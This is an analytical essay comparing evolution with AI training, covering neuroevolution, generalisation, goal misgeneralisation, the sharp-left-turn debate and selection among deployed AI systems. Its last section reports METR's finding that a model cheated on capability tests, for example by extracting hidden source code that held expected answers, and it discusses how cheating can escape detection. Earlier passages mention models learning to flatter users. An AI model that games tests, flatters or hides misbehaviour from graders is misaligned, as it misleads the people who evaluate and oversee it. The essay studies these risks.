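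Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, showed that a simple form of evolution follows the same path as gradient descent. They start with one network and add a small random number, with mean zero and variance σ², to each parameter. If this mutation changes the loss by ΔU, they accept it with probability

min(1, e^(−βΔU)),

where β sets how strictly they reject harmful mutations. Mutations in opposite directions are equally likely, but those that lower the loss survive more often. For small mutations, the average change in a parameter x per attempt is therefore

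−(βσ²/2) · ∂U/∂x.

The average path follows gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, and individual runs vary around it. If only mutations that do not raise the loss are accepted, the average step still follows the negative gradient, but its length no longer depends on the gradient's size.

Simulations agreed with the mathematics. For a network with 90 parameters that learned a sine wave, the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely followed gradient descent. The average of 100 runs did the same for a network with 7,489 parameters. The averages stopped following gradient descent when mutations were too large.

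The result requires very small mutations and a loss that depends only on the parameters, and it describes an average over runs. The two methods are not equally fast, because gradient descent calculates the direction at each step, while the mutation method finds it by trial and error. Under the stricter rule, and with a gradient that keeps the same direction, systematic progress in a network with N parameters overtakes random wandering only after about πN attempts, which is about 23,500 for the larger network in the simulations and over a trillion for Llama 3.1 405B.

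The second link concerns how well a system copes with conditions it has not met. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Developers reduce this with regularisation, such as a penalty on large or numerous connections. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, asked whether a cost on connections between genes would have the same effect in evolution. They defined fitness as

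b − λc,

where b is how closely the adult organism matches the current target, c measures the strength of the connections and λ sets their cost. Dekel and Alon's model of the *lac* proteins has the same benefit-minus-cost form.

The simulated organisms evolved towards three targets in turn, taken from a family of eight built from the same parts. When the target changed every two generations, the population settled on one compromise that matched none of the three but did best on average. When it changed every four million generations, the population became fixed on the first target. At intermediate rates, development could produce all three targets and, less often, three related ones. With a suitable penalty on connections, it could produce all eight.

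Kouvaris and colleagues conclude that evolution and learning are instances of the same algorithmic principles, and *Evolutionary Connectionism* calls the connection "much more than a superficial analogy". The simulations support this for evolution in which mutations are rare enough that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. The penalty on connections also has to be neither too weak nor too strong. New conditions have to share parts with old ones, so the penalty would not prepare an organism for an entirely unfamiliar environment.

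Both links also leave out competing lineages. Whitelam and colleagues change a single network, and Kouvaris and colleagues represent the whole population with one genotype. We can therefore learn little from their results about hedging against bad periods, which depends on how lineages multiply.

### Why an average score does not reward hedging

A bad period reduces a lineage's starting size in every later period, which is why geometric-mean fitness determines its long-run growth. A low score on one training example does not reduce the number of later examples in this way. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) notes that reinforcement learning generally aims at the expected return, which is an arithmetic average. A system that plays a game badly may lose all the remaining points in that game, but the loss does not carry over to the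 next one.

The consequence for hedging is an inference rather than a published result. If we treat the growth factors of the two cell types from the first section as scores on two equally common kinds of task, type A scores 3 and 0.2, and type B scores 1.5 and 0.9.

| Rule for combining the scores | A | B | Favoured type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.6 | 1.2 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.77 | 1.16 | B |
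| Worst score | 0.2 | 0.9 | B |

Training on the average score favours A, while selection favours B if all the cells of a lineage meet the same condition at once.

Adding varied examples does not automatically produce a hedged design. A has the higher average score until the second kind of task makes up 68% of the training examples, although under the geometric mean B overtakes it at 32%. Developers who want B can include more of the difficult tasks or train on the worst score instead of the average. They may not have to choose between A and B, because a network that recognises the task from its input can act like A on the first kind and like B on the second, which would give an average of 1.95. This corresponds to regulation in a cell, and it fails when the network misidentifies the task or receives one that training did not include.

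Text prediction is an important exception. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next, so minimising the average loss maximises the geometric mean of those probabilities. If the model gave that text a probability of 0.001, the loss is about ten times what it would be at 0.5. The average loss is lowest when the model matches its probabilities to how often each continuation occurs, as Kelly's gambler does with his bets. The model therefore hedges its predictions, but this does not make it cautious when it later acts to earn a score.

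### Evolution as evidence about AI

The debate over what evolution implies for AI mostly concerns goals. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between the training process, which searches for a network that scores well, and a network that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. The network's objective can differ from the one used to train it. In their example, a system earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. It may learn to go to doors or to red things, and it would get the same training score either way. If it later meets blue doors and other objects that are red, it may skilfully head for the red objects instead of the doors.

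Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an example of a mismatch between what a process selects for and the aims of what it produces. Selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced brains with other aims, and many people choose not to have children. They warn that the comparison would not survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that a mismatch can happen, but it cannot show how often one will happen.

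Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, arguing that a search that selects only for outward behaviour tends to find whatever mechanism is easiest to reach. Squirrels, for example, hoard nuts by instinct, without a plan to survive the winter and reproduce. Humans like sugar because sweetness used to indicate nutritious food, though in modern food it no longer reliably does. They suspect that language models similarly acquired a drive to flatter users because flattery often earned a reward in training. On this view, advanced AI would pursue strange substitutes for what its developers wanted.

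The differences between evolution and training do not refute this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares stress them, and caution against biological analogies in general. They think gradient descent is even less likely than evolution to produce friendship or honesty, because it has room to store detailed patterns of behaviour, whereas evolution needed a simple solution. But this difference makes evolution weaker evidence for any particular outcome, including a bad one, so the case for a bad outcome has to rest on how training works.

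Bacteria give some support to the more modest claim that selection finds imperfect substitutes. *E. coli*'s cAMP loop is a rule of thumb that gives nearly the best growth on lactose but fails on glycerol. The cell has no goals, so this is evidence only about rules that work in some conditions but not others. Laboratory populations also grew better on glycerol once they were selected for growth on it. The corresponding danger in AI is a failure that appears only after training has ended and is not corrected further.

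In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes questions whether the comparison fits the way people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like those of a human. For the evolution analogy to hold, as he defines it, an automated search must find the system and do most of the design work, and the finished system must be able to think without help from the search. Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves, as they have designed earlier ones. He prefers to compare the program's code to the genome, and training to what a person learns during a lifetime.

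One of his reasons is that automated search works best for algorithms that are complicated but take little computing to run. An image classifier is a good example because it needs a lot of detailed knowledge but can label an image quickly. A learning algorithm follows fairly simple principles but may need weeks of computing, so searching through millions of them would take a huge amount of computing.

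This is a good objection to treating programmers as bystanders, but in one respect the analogy describes current systems better than Byrnes's alternative does. Language models usually answer questions without changing their parameters, so the finished network works without the training process. Byrnes would reply that such a system is not enough for AGI. He also expects difficult problems with a system's goals on either path, and does not know which would be safer.

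In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that human abilities grew explosively for reasons specific to evolution. He is responding to some researchers' argument that this growth came after evolution built brains that learned much faster than evolution itself, and that AI training could lead to a similar jump. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but most of that knowledge dies with them, while selection only slightly changes the next generation. Once humans could pass on more of what they learned, abilities could accumulate much faster. Gradient descent already keeps what a network learns from one step to the next, so AI has no comparable loss to overcome.

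*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objects that Pope's account is misleading about evolutionary history. Even if his explanation is right, it removes only one reason to expect a jump, the precedent of human history. AI systems might still improve suddenly for another reason, such as taking over the research that improves them.

Other critics dispute what the human case shows. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts copies of human genes and finds humans more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. By that measure, selection for spreading genes worked. But this measures success so far, while Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with what happens when new options let people pursue their aims without reproducing. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution has no goals and that trained AI systems now provide better evidence.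 The second point is more useful because experimenters can change an AI's training and observe the result, whereas human evolution happened only once.

John Wentworth looks for conclusions that do not depend on a single historical case. His selection theorems would state what kinds of agent are favoured by natural selection, AI training or economic competition in a broad range of environments. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *15*, he discusses *E. coli* and financial markets as possible examples of agents. According to one result described in *Selection Theorems*, agents whose internal state affects their choices may pursue several goals at once, accepting only changes that set back none of those goals, instead of maximising a single quantity.

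Suppose a system with two goals holds item A, which serves the first goal, and refuses to exchange it for B plus a small bonus. If the system held B instead, it would refuse to exchange it for A plus the bonus. No single ranking of the items can explain both refusals, but a rule that protects both goals can. The theorem shows that any strategy of another form is inferior to some available one, but it does not show that selection will find the better strategy. *E. coli*'s slow growth on glycerol illustrates that it may not.

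### Selection among deployed systems

Companies and users also choose between finished AI systems. Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this amounts to natural selection because systems differ, new versions inherit features from old ones, and the more successful versions spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and warns that such competition often favours selfish traits, meaning those that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more capable but less understandable successors would count as selfish, whatever its aims.

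According to *The Selfish Machine*, variation, inheritance and differences in success are only the minimum conditions for natural selection, and some cases that meet them are marginal. These conditions do not determine which traits spread. Dog breeding meets all three, and breeders have used it to produce obedient animals. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on what buyers reward. It is more plausible where speed and profit determine which system spreads than where buyers or regulators can detect and reject harmful behaviour.

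Multiplication matters again when products compete for users, though it plays little part in training on an average score. All copies of a model share the same flaws and can lose their users at once. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, notes that a US government export-control directive had removed Anthropic's model Fable 5 from public access. A product that gained and lost users as type A gains and loses cells would shrink in the long run. Competition could then favour a safer product that grows more slowly. But if bad periods are rare and rivals grow quickly between them, a cautious company may not survive long enough to benefit from its caution.

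### When a model fits the score too closely

Recent tests show that a model's score can be a poor measure of its ability. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

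| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Discard them | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and counting them as successes treats cheating as programming skill. Based on other results, METR believed that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the usual method puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

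The cheating is consistent with training that rewarded passing tests more than solving tasks as intended. But METR observed the finished model, not its training, and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The results also do not show that the model has a lasting goal of getting high scores, or that it performs badly outside its training conditions, as a narrowly tuned optimum would. To test the role of training, developers could train some copies of a model with scoring that rewards cheating and others with scoring that does not, then compare them on new tasks under the same instructions.

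Biology has no exact equivalent of this cheating. A developer wants something that the score only partly measures, whereas the bacteria that survived ampicillin by delaying their growth were selected only for survival.

Penalties for cheating may not close that gap. Suppose honest attempts pass 40% of the time, while undetected cheating passes 90% of the time and detected cheating always fails. Cheating then has the higher average score unless graders catch at least 56% of it, and methods that are harder to detect score higher still. METR therefore considers it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI reported incidents to it. If later models appear to misbehave much less, METR warns, they may have become better at avoiding detection, and outside tests before release could not settle whether they had improved or were hiding their misbehaviour.
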